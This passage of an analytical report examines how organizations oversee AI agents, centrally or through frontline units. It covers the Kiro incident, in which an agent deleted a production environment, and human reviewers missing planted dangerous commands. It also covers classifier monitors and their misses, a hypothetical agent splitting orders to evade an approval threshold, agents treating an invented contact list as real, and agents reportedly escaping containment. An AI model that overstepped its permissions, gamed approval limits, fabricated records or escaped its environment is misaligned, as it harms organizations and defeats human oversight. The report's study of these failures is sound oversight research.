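OutSystems also makes a stronger claim for central platforms than its data support. Alexander first writes that organizations with centralized governance iterate 58 percent faster, but later writes that 58 percent of them report faster iteration, which appears to be the underlying result. That result does not show how much faster they iterate, and neither statement concerns safety. McKinsey found that organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI had an average maturity score of 2.6, against 1.8 for those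 without one. However, the score partly measures governance, so appointing an owner may raise it without making any agent safer.

For most companies, the choice of arrangement is still largely ahead. In the OutSystems survey, 96 percent of organizations already used agents in some capacity. But IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that in a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries from May and June 2026, no more than 12 percent were expanding agents beyond trials in any one business function.

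### Amazon's Kiro incident

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to examine their AWS costs, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment," and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that they would normally have needed for the changes.

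Amazon disputes the emphasis and attributes the interruption to user error. It says a misconfigured role gave too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected."

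AWS employees also told the Financial Times that another of Amazon's AI tools had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and in a later statement it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false."

In both accounts of the December incident, the engineer's access was too broad and the agent could use it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the system by hand. But if the Financial Times is right about the missing approval, the agent's changes also bypassed a check that normally applied to people. Afterward, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems customers use. AWS had left a permission choice to the people doing the work, and after that choice went wrong, it replaced part of their discretion with a general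 rule.

IMDA suggests a common rule, that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This would not have prevented the incident, because on the Financial Times's account Kiro had exactly the engineer's authority. IMDA also advises giving an agent only the access its task requires, which would have been more useful. AWS lists code assistance as an example of its lowest tier, provided the agent cannot change shared systems. Kiro did not meet that condition when it had an engineer's access to production. A company that classifies agents by product name could therefore put an agent in the lowest tier even when it has permission to delete a live system.

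Amazon's retail website had several outages in one week in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report that an internal briefing note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents." According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times said that Amazon removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, although Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats such rules as fact. The December change is better evidence that Amazon tightened its rules, because Amazon announced it.

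Mandatory peer review is still a federated remedy. The company requires the check, but another engineer does it, so requests need not wait for a central office. The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as a person's. The second engineer can prevent a similar accident only if they see what the agent is about to do and know enough about the system to recognize the danger.

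## Do frontline units know enough to oversee agents?

Frontline authority has the same weakness as AWS's peer review, because a team's right to stop an agent is of little use if nobody on the team can tell when the agent is going wrong. Supporters of frontline authority say that people close to the work notice errors that headquarters would miss. Supporters of central authority doubt that busy employees understand agents well enough, or read the agents' requests closely enough, to notice much. Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly support both views, largely because the two sides are talking about different kinds of knowledge.

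### Three kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of the task means knowing what good work looks like in a particular job. The retailer's grocery team knows, for example, that it must not promote peanut biscuits to households that have asked for nut-free products. Frontline units hold most of this knowledge, and much of it is unwritten.

Knowledge of typical failures means knowing, for example, that agents can forget an instruction during a long job or report a step they never completed. A team running one agent may see few such failures in a year. A central function that collects incidents from every unit will see more, and the vendor more still.

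Someone also has to know what this agent has just done, including which records it read, what it assumed and which tools it used. Neither the unit nor the center knows this automatically. The unit sees the results and the center may store the logs, but someone has to read those logs.

Skilled people can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. One could judge the code an agent wrote but knew little about the agent itself, which another team had set up, and did not know who had chosen the underlying model.

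### A correct answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society. Biologists and computer scientists at the laboratory test agents on ordinary research tasks. They give the agents prepared tasks, then examine the outputs and the records of the agents' work rather than watching them continuously.

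One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent's final figures fell within the accepted range, so the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

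The scientists needed knowledge of the proper method to recognize this error and the record of the agent's steps to find it. Checking the answer alone would not have been enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only their outputs.

But the records can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Someone who knows the task can sometimes find a shorter check. The laboratory's lead researcher plots the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate, and knows that something is wrong if they do not. But if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, the plot could still look plausible.

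Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene in time only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and have real control over it. They recommend that organizations using agents provide dedicated time, training and staff for oversight, and treat it as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload. Organizations should also specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records, order a rerun or contest a result. For high-stakes work, they should decide what expertise a reviewer needs.

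The study does not test whether these measures reduce errors. Its main setting was also unusually favorable to oversight, because the laboratory's staff were there to scrutinize agents, and a marketing team will have less time for that. The recommendation on authority has some support from hospitals. *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) describes a heart clinic that sometimes began procedures without the patient's history. Staff had often pointed this out, but nobody listened. The clinic's own data improved after it began discussing every lapse immediately. Vogus also describes a children's intensive care unit that learned to defer to respiratory therapists on breathing, then returned to its old habits when the leader who had encouraged this left. He says researchers still have no clear method for making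 an unreliable organization reliable.

### How closely people watch agents

Organizations already depend heavily on human judgment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

The most detailed figures on what users do come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns (stretches of work between starting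 and stopping), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many errors people catch. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17 percent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up earlier, even in their first sessions.

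People were involved less often in harder tasks. On the company's programming interface, which customers use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the agent is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong.

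The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed its code afterward, often with shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a record of what it had done or passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They also found the code slow to check because they had not written it. One developer still read and approved every line that belonged to a larger system. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and Passi worked on both this study and the laboratory one, so the two are not fully independent.

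### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action. This figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most of the actions were probably safe. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that people do exercise judgment when asked about a whole task.

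Anthropic ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. During each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

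A classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers had approved 800 of those. They stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

The result is strong evidence that having people approve a stream of routine requests is a poor safeguard. It is weaker evidence about frontline units, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no system of their own to lose. An engineer might check a command more carefully if it could delete the team's database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most manual approvals with the classifier by default from August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepted that constant approvals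 do not keep people safe, but pointed to the 11 percent of commands that the classifier missed. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about its resistance to attackers.

People can also miss errors when they have only a few pieces of work to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. In one of these, a billing task, the code ignored refunds. Participants could have found this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance was zero.

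Participants fixed 28 percent of these hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 cases, but this often meant only rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of cases.

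Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. On this evidence, a company should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work and not assume that its most frequent agent users will be its best overseers.

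Medicine has a longer record of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent. Experience reduced the effect, but it remained large, although real systems may be wrong much less often than this one.

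General training in AI does not remove the bias either. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

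Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent shows its user so that it set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. An office that judged the display by reviewers' satisfaction could easily make oversight worse.

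### A reviewer with 300 requests

Suppose the retailer's grocery agent sends its reviewer 300 requests a day to approve offers, and three of them are harmful. The reviewer has one hour to review them, or 12 seconds per request. The oversight office considers a filter that would send on only the 30 requests it rates riskiest and approve the other 270 automatically. The reviewer would then have two minutes for each. Assume that those 30 include two of the three harmful requests. All these figures are invented.

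| What the reviewer receives | Harmful requests included | Stopped if the reviewer detects 10 percent | Stopped if the reviewer detects 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 requests | 3 a day | 0.3 a day | 2.1 a day |
| The riskiest 30 | 2 a day | 0.2 a day | 1.4 a day |

At either detection rate, the filter alone makes things worse, because one harmful request a day never reaches the reviewer. With these figures, the filter helps only if the shorter list makes the reviewer attentive enough to raise detection by more than half. If detection rises from 10 percent to 70 percent, for example, the reviewer stops 28 of the 60 harmful requests in 20 working days instead of six.

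The filter will also tend to keep missing the same sort of request. If it ranks offers by the size of the discount, it will approve sending a nut-free household a 50-cent coupon for peanut biscuits every time the agent proposes it. The reviewer could check ten of the other 270 requests at random. That sample would include the harmful request about once every 27 days, and a reviewer who detects 70 percent of harmful requests would catch it about once every 39 days. This is slow, but the team would eventually learn what the filter misses.

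The approval rate will not reveal whether the reviewer is paying attention. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of the 300 requests, barely fewer than someone who approved every request without reading it. The office would learn more by planting a few harmful requests, as the research firm did in Anthropic's experiment, and it could block any that the reviewer approved.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which the reviewer tires as requests accumulate. Safety peaked when the system sent the reviewer a moderate share of actions and fell when it sent more. This follows largely from the assumption that people tire, but Turan also tested how consistently people judge risk. Reviewers who labeled 125 deliberately difficult actions agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0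 is the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers at the retailer might therefore choose different lists of the riskiest 30.

The agent's accuracy alone also doesn't determine the right length for the list. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 30 percent of its work and the other 39 percent.

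### Would a central monitor do better?

Advocates of central oversight can answer that these failures are a reason to move oversight away from frontline units. A central monitor covers far more cases than any team, and an automated one is not subject to fatigue. The classifier's detection rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. AI News reports that OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents did better than employees' own reports, though the comparison leaves out any problems that both missed.

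The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so recognizing them required attention more than knowledge of a particular team's work, but many actions are dangerous only in context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history. Anthropic advises against using the classifier as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

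A central monitor can also mistake ordinary work for a threat. According to Anthropic's instructions for administrators, the classifier by default treats only the agent's working folder and code repository as trusted. It blocks the agent from saving files to a team's cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted. The company recommends describing the organization's systems to the classifier as one would to a new engineer. Carrier crews learned what normal operations looked like through constant training, but people who already have that knowledge must supply it to a classifier.

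Other automated overseers also reject correct work, but for different reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgments by AI models on whether work complied with rules. When the work came with an elaborate record of how it was done, some models confidently rejected correct work. A company that measured only how many errors its monitor caught would not notice this problem, but its teams would, and they might start looking for ways around the monitor.

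A central team of human specialists would have more time than the grocery reviewer and know more about how agents fail, but it would still have to learn why the peanut coupon is harmful. A specialist who works inside the unit, as Hopkins recommends for process safety, could learn this from colleagues. Similarly, a team that included both biologists and computer scientists found the fruit fly error.

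The retailer could also divide the work by the knowledge it requires. The office would run the automated monitor and tell every team about failures seen elsewhere, while the grocery team would describe its normal offers, add the rule about nuts and check a sample of finished work. The retailer would have to decide how far a team's description of normal work may loosen the monitor. In Anthropic's system, an exception added by a developer can override some of the organization's rules, but administrators can set prohibitions that no developer can override. With a similar arrangement, the grocery team could exempt its weekly half-price promotion from the monitor's warnings, but it could not lift the rule that keeps one product line's agent out of another's customer records.

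## Do failures stay inside the unit that caused them?

A grocery team that knows its customers can catch a peanut coupon sent to a nut-free household, because the team has all the information it needs to recognize the mistake. Other failures are not visible from inside any one unit. Each agent may follow its own rules, and each team may find nothing wrong with its own agent, but the agents together break a company rule, or they all make the same mistake on the same day. These failures are the main argument for giving some oversight to a central function, since a unit cannot manage risks it cannot see. But a central function can also cause failures that reach every unit.

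### Five messages in one day

The retailer's five agents can each keep to the limit of one message a day and still send the same customer five messages between them. Each team's log shows one message to that customer, which is within the limit, so even a more attentive reviewer on any of the teams would find nothing wrong.

Smaller breaches would be routine. Suppose 10,000 customers buy from all five lines, and each agent writes to a random fifth of them every day. Customers receive an average of one message a day, but about 2,600 of them receive two or more. If the agents all pick the same 2,000 customers, perhaps because they read the same purchase records, each of those customers receives five.

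Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, call this a cumulative sum violation. In their example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and it makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each purchase is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second, and nothing checks the total. Better checks on single purchases would not catch this, so the company also needs a check on the total. Kurady and colleagues describe software for this check but report no test of it.

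They also describe a check that runs too early. An insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The check runs when the first document shows $210,000, so the account passes without review, and a later document adds $75,000. The retailer could make the same mistake with its two-hour delay on messages. If it checks a customer's consent only when an agent writes a message, a customer who withdraws consent an hour later will still receive the message.

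A shared counter would prevent the five messages by requiring each agent to reserve the day's contact with a customer before writing to them. The counter has to identify the customer correctly, and Kurady and colleagues warn that aliases and multiple accounts defeat such checks. Someone also has to decide which team gets the contact. If the rule is first come, first served, every team has a reason to schedule its agent just after midnight. The teams could avoid both problems without a central office by taking one weekday each, but they would first have to learn that customers were receiving five messages, which none of their logs would show.

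### Restrictions recorded in another department

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which the missing information is a fact rather than a total. A research department has a secret project called Titan. The department's agent notes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in Titan. The marketing agent, instructed to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an email about the improvement. Only the research department's records show that the name Titan must not leave the company.

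Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, argue that no check inside marketing could reliably prevent this. Marketing would see the same information if Titan were not secret, so a check that uses only that information must give the same answer in both cases. It would either let the secret out when Titan is secret or block a harmless email when it isn't.

One study tested eight language models on 160 simulated workflows that risked breaking company policy. The workflows involved 17 agents in seven departments, and each agent had only its own department's rules. The agents broke policy in 14 percent of cases with the most cautious model and 98 percent with the least cautious. This range suggests that caution helps even when an agent doesn't know the relevant rule, since it can ask before it sends anything. A newer model might ask more often, but it still could not look up a restriction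 that only another department had recorded.

Wu and Gong's remedy lets the departments keep their data separate. A label stays attached to any information derived from the Titan records, even after an agent has reworded it. Before an email leaves the company, marketing's software queries the research department's software, which returns only a yes or no on whether outsiders may see the information. This caught 96 percent of the violations, compared with 74 percent for a language model that judged each action without information from other departments. But the reported figures imply that it also blocked about 11 of 40 legitimate workflows, while the language model blocked none. The remedy works only for restrictions that somebody has written down, and it was tested only on a benchmark that Wu and Gong designed themselves.

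This design is a good example of federated oversight. Each department keeps its secrets and writes its own restrictions, but all of them must use the same labels and answer one another's questions. If one department refuses, it leaves a gap for the others, so the labels have to be a mandatory minimum.

### How errors travel

Agents also pass mistakes to one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in six software frameworks for teams of agents and measured how many agents adopted it. In five of the six, every agent eventually did, including in teams with designated reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs to their origins. The error stayed in the part of the system where it began in only 10 runs, and it typically passed through five recorded steps before anyone could see a symptom. These parts are things like an agent's working notes and messages,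 not company departments. The sample leaves out errors that somebody caught, so it shows how far uncaught errors travel but not how often errors escape.

An error can spread through a shared file without any message between agents. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. As Reid and colleagues recount, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

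Permissions can spread in a similar way. The retailer's platform stops the toys agent from opening the grocery records, but the toys agent could ask the grocery agent to look something up. If the grocery agent treats the request as authorized, the toys agent gets the data without breaking its own limits. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. Units can also harm one another by using up a shared resource. Reid and colleagues describe agents that draw on one daily allowance for a paid online service. No agent has a reason to hold back, so the allowance runs out and even the agents that used little must stop.

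### The Gradient Institute's two reports

The Gradient Institute in Australia has published two reports on such failures. The first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), argued that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organization controls all of them. In one of its hypothetical examples, a retailer's inventory agent tries to keep products in stock while another agent tries to limit the cash tied up in them. The second agent starts to require the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts.

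The 2025 report explained how to identify and analyze such risks but left the remedies to its readers, and it acknowledged having little data on real failures. The framework the institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026 adds controls. The table lists the framework's main types of failure among agents within one organization, and also the confused deputy, which the framework classes as an authorization failure.

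| Failure | What happens | Controls in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Miscommunication | One agent leaves something out and the next fills the gap wrongly | Fixed forms for handing over work; instructions to ask about empty fields |
| Cascading error | Later agents build on an early mistake | Checks between stages; a check of the final result against the original request |
| False consensus | Agents agree on the same wrong answer | Different models; hiding the other agents' answers until each has replied |
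| Drift | An invented fact becomes part of the shared record | Recording where each file came from; regular comparison with outside sources |
| Leakage | Information supplied for one person or task appears in another | Separate working memory; giving agents only data that they may pass on |
| Confused deputy | An agent without permission gets another agent to act | Checking authority again at every sensitive action |

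Reid and colleagues assign all these controls to the organization as a whole. A unit could apply some of them alone, such as separate working memory. But fixed forms require both sides to agree, and checking the final result requires someone who can see the entire task.

The framework also covers agents that belong to several organizations under shared rules. Here an "organisation" may be a division or even a team, if it has its own authority. Each participant may see everything its own agents do and still miss a harmful pattern they contribute to. A company that lets every unit govern its own agents can therefore create a problem among its units that normally arises between companies.

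Reid and colleagues think that much of what organizations know about managing people still applies to agents. Organizations can limit each agent's permissions, separate the power to start an action from the power to approve it, preserve records and investigate suppliers. But agents differ from employees because they work faster, have no job to lose, may exist only for a single task and may come to exchange messages that people cannot read. Reid and colleagues also claim that one flaw copied across many agents has no equivalent among employees who think independently. This is slightly too strong, since the operators at Three Mile Island had all learned the same mistaken priority in training.

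### Agents that fail together

In an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed together on 36.3 percent of missions, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were independent. These figures imply that each agent failed on 36 to 40 percent of missions, and that when one failed, the other did too at least 90 percent of the time. Agents that received the mission separately and never saw each other's work also tended to fail together, so errors passed from one agent to the other cannot explain the whole effect. Using models from different vendors weakened the link but did not remove it.

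*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how much independent judgment a group of agents provides. By a standard formula, N agents are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The correlation was about 0.68 for agents on the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models lowered the correlation to about 0.40, but ten agents were still equivalent to only 2.2.

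Programming tests show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of 12 models and 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so using a variety of models may offer less protection in the future.

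*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. The retailer could move its grocery agent to another vendor's model, but all five agents would still misprice their offers if they read the same faulty price file.

### Twenty units and one setting

In a hypothetical company, 20 units run agents. Under one design, each unit chooses its own settings and has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure each year. Under the other, all 20 units share the same settings, with a 1 percent chance each year of a serious failure in every unit at once.

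| | 20 separate settings | One shared setting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unit failures a year | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one unit fails | 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent | 1 percent |
| Chance that six or more units fail | About 1 in 29 million | 1 percent |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 percent |

Both designs average 20 unit failures a century, but the shared setting produces all 20 at once. The timing may not matter to the company if each failure means a few thousand dollars in refunds. It matters a great deal if the company can survive losing five units but not six, or if it relies on healthy units to cover for a failed one.

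The company could easily draw the wrong conclusion from its own experience. It has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a failure with the shared setting, but only a 13 percent chance with separate settings. Managers who compare the two records after a decade will probably conclude that the shared setting is safer.

The example overstates the advantage of separate settings in two ways. First, central specialists may write a better setting than 20 busy teams would. If they reduce its yearly chance of failure to 0.2 percent, the expected number of unit failures falls from 0.2 to 0.04, although a failure would still hit every unit. Second, the 20 units are unlikely to fail independently. If they all use the same vendor's model, a fault in the model can reach every unit, however each has configured its agents.

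A company can also release a shared setting in stages. Suppose one unit tries each new setting first, and the trial exposes nine faults in ten before the other 19 units adopt it. The expected number of unit failures falls to 0.01 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), or 0.029 a year, and the chance of total failure falls to 0.1 percent. But a trial in one unit cannot expose faults that appear only when several units act together. If the retailer had tried its contact limit on the clothing agent alone, each customer would have received one message, and the trial would have missed the fault.

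### The center as a single point of failure

In 2025, Reid and colleagues warned that cautious management can concentrate risk. Standardizing on one agent model makes testing and control easier, but it exposes the entire organization to any flaw in that model. Central enforcement software carries the same risk. If the retailer's shared counter stops working, the five agents must either send nothing or send without a limit. Sending nothing is better for discounts, but the grocery agent's food warnings should bypass the counter.

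There is little direct evidence on this risk. *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Banerjee) compared ways of checking the work of a small team of agents on 50 reading questions. One central check at the end gave answers about as good as separate checks by each agent and took 22 seconds per question instead of 102. The paper warns that the failure of a central controller may stop the whole system, but it did not test such a failure.

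Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated hospitals with a central register and software that settles conflicts between departments' agents. Incidents fell by 56 to 63 percent compared with no governance. The simulation used assumed probabilities and detection rates throughout, so this is hardly a forecast. It is more useful for showing what could go wrong. Hospitals that stopped halfway through adopting the system lost about 80 percent of the benefit, and the overhead of centralization grew faster than the number of agents. One likely reason is that doubling the number of units from 20 to 40 raises the number of pairs that might affect one another from 190 to 780.

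### What to centralize and where to keep variety

Functions that only observe agents are much safer to centralize than those that change what agents do. If the retailer's register omits an agent or its cross-unit monitor breaks down, the company loses information, but each agent's limits and each team's checks still work. But a wrong limit sent to every agent takes effect everywhere at once. This favors centralizing the register, the collection of incidents, and a monitor that counts messages per customer and compares discounts across all five lines.

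*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that an independent function own the register, and that the register list the models, prompts, tools and data that several agents share as well as the agents themselves. With such a list, the retailer could see before a failure that all five agents depend on one price file. The paper treats failures among agents on the same model as almost perfectly correlated. The correlation measured among forecasters was lower, at 0.68, but a company needs the list in either case.

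Some rules, such as the daily contact limit, have to be central because they apply to totals across units. The office can release changes to these rules in stages and leave each unit's own limits in place. The clothing agent's cap of $40,000 a day in offers would then still hold if the office's software failed.

Units should use the same customer identifiers, labels and forms, because differences in these cause errors. Reid and colleagues note that two agents can exchange a field called "deadline" and give it different meanings. Variety is more useful in the checks, and some checks should use neither the agent's model nor its data. For example, before the grocery agent sends a food warning, a simple program could compare the product number with the supplier's own recall notice. That would probably protect customers better than a second language model reading the same purchase records.

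## Who can stop a running agent, and how quickly?

A program that compares food warnings with the supplier's notices can show that the grocery agent is wrong, but the agent will keep writing to customers until something stops it. Organizations have to decide who may halt an agent, how much evidence that person needs, and who may restart it. OpenAI had to revise its answers to these questions several times during 2026, after its agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them.

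### Stopping and restarting

An organization can safely let many more people stop an agent than restart one. If an analyst stops the clothing agent over a harmless oddity, the retailer loses a few hours of sales before restarting the agent. If a manager restarts an agent that is still faulty, the harm resumes, and colleagues who see the agent running will assume somebody has checked it. Similarly, junior sailors on the carriers could suspend flights but not resume them.

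Halting and restarting an agent also require different knowledge. A suspicion can justify a halt. Before a restart, someone has to find out what went wrong, whether the repair works and whether other agents have the same fault. A single team often can't see those other agents. The retailer could let anyone in a product line halt that line's agent and let the head of the line restart it after a minor problem. After a leak of customer data or a fault in a shared file, a restart would need the oversight office's consent. The minimum rules would have to define the serious cases beforehand, because otherwise the head of the line, who has a sales target to meet, would decide whether the problem had been minor.

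### How sure someone has to be

Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a halt would then prevent, and C the harm that halting would cause. Halting does less expected harm than letting the agent run when p × H is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C / H.

Suppose an analyst suspects that the clothing agent is putting other people's addresses in its messages. A needless halt would cost $2,000 in lost sales, and a leak would cost $1 million. Halting is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2 percent, so the analyst should stop the agent even if the suspicion is 99 percent likely to be mistaken. At exactly 0.2 percent, the retailer would break even, because 500 halts would cost $1 million and prevent one $1 million leak on average, even though the other 499 halts were unnecessary. A manager who judged analysts by how often their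 halts proved justified would discourage them from halting when they should.

The formula includes C for every halt. If the retailer includes it only for unnecessary halts, the threshold becomes C / (C + H), which makes almost no difference here.

It matters more that the people who could halt the agent bear unequal shares of the costs. The figures in the table are invented.

| Who decides | Cost of a halt to them | Cost of a leak to them | They halt if the chance exceeds |
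|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for the whole retailer | $2,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.2 percent |
| Clothing team | $2,000 | $100,000 | 2 percent |
| Oversight office | $100 in staff time | $1,000,000 | 0.01 percent |

At a 1 percent chance of a leak, the clothing team would keep the agent running although the retailer would want it stopped. The office would halt the agent too readily. If it did so whenever the chance of a leak was 0.01 percent, preventing one leak would take 10,000 halts and cost the retailer $20 million. If both could stop the agent, the team's reluctance would no longer keep it running, but the office would still be too cautious. The retailer could report the sales lost to needless halts alongside the office's other results, as long as it does not punish individual mistakes.

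Nobody can tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.3 percent chance during an incident, so the formula is more useful beforehand, for writing a standing instruction such as "stop unless you can rule out a leak."

Staff may want to investigate before they halt an agent, which is reasonable if it can do little harm in the meantime. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent is dangerous, a halt costs $2,000, and an investigation would settle the question in 30 minutes. Investigating first avoids a needless halt nine times in ten, an expected saving of $1,800. If a faulty agent does $100 of harm a minute, the delay has an expected cost of only $300. At $1,000 a minute, the expected cost of the delay is $3,000, and staff should halt first and investigate afterward. The two choices have the same expected cost at $600 a minute.

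### When halting does harm

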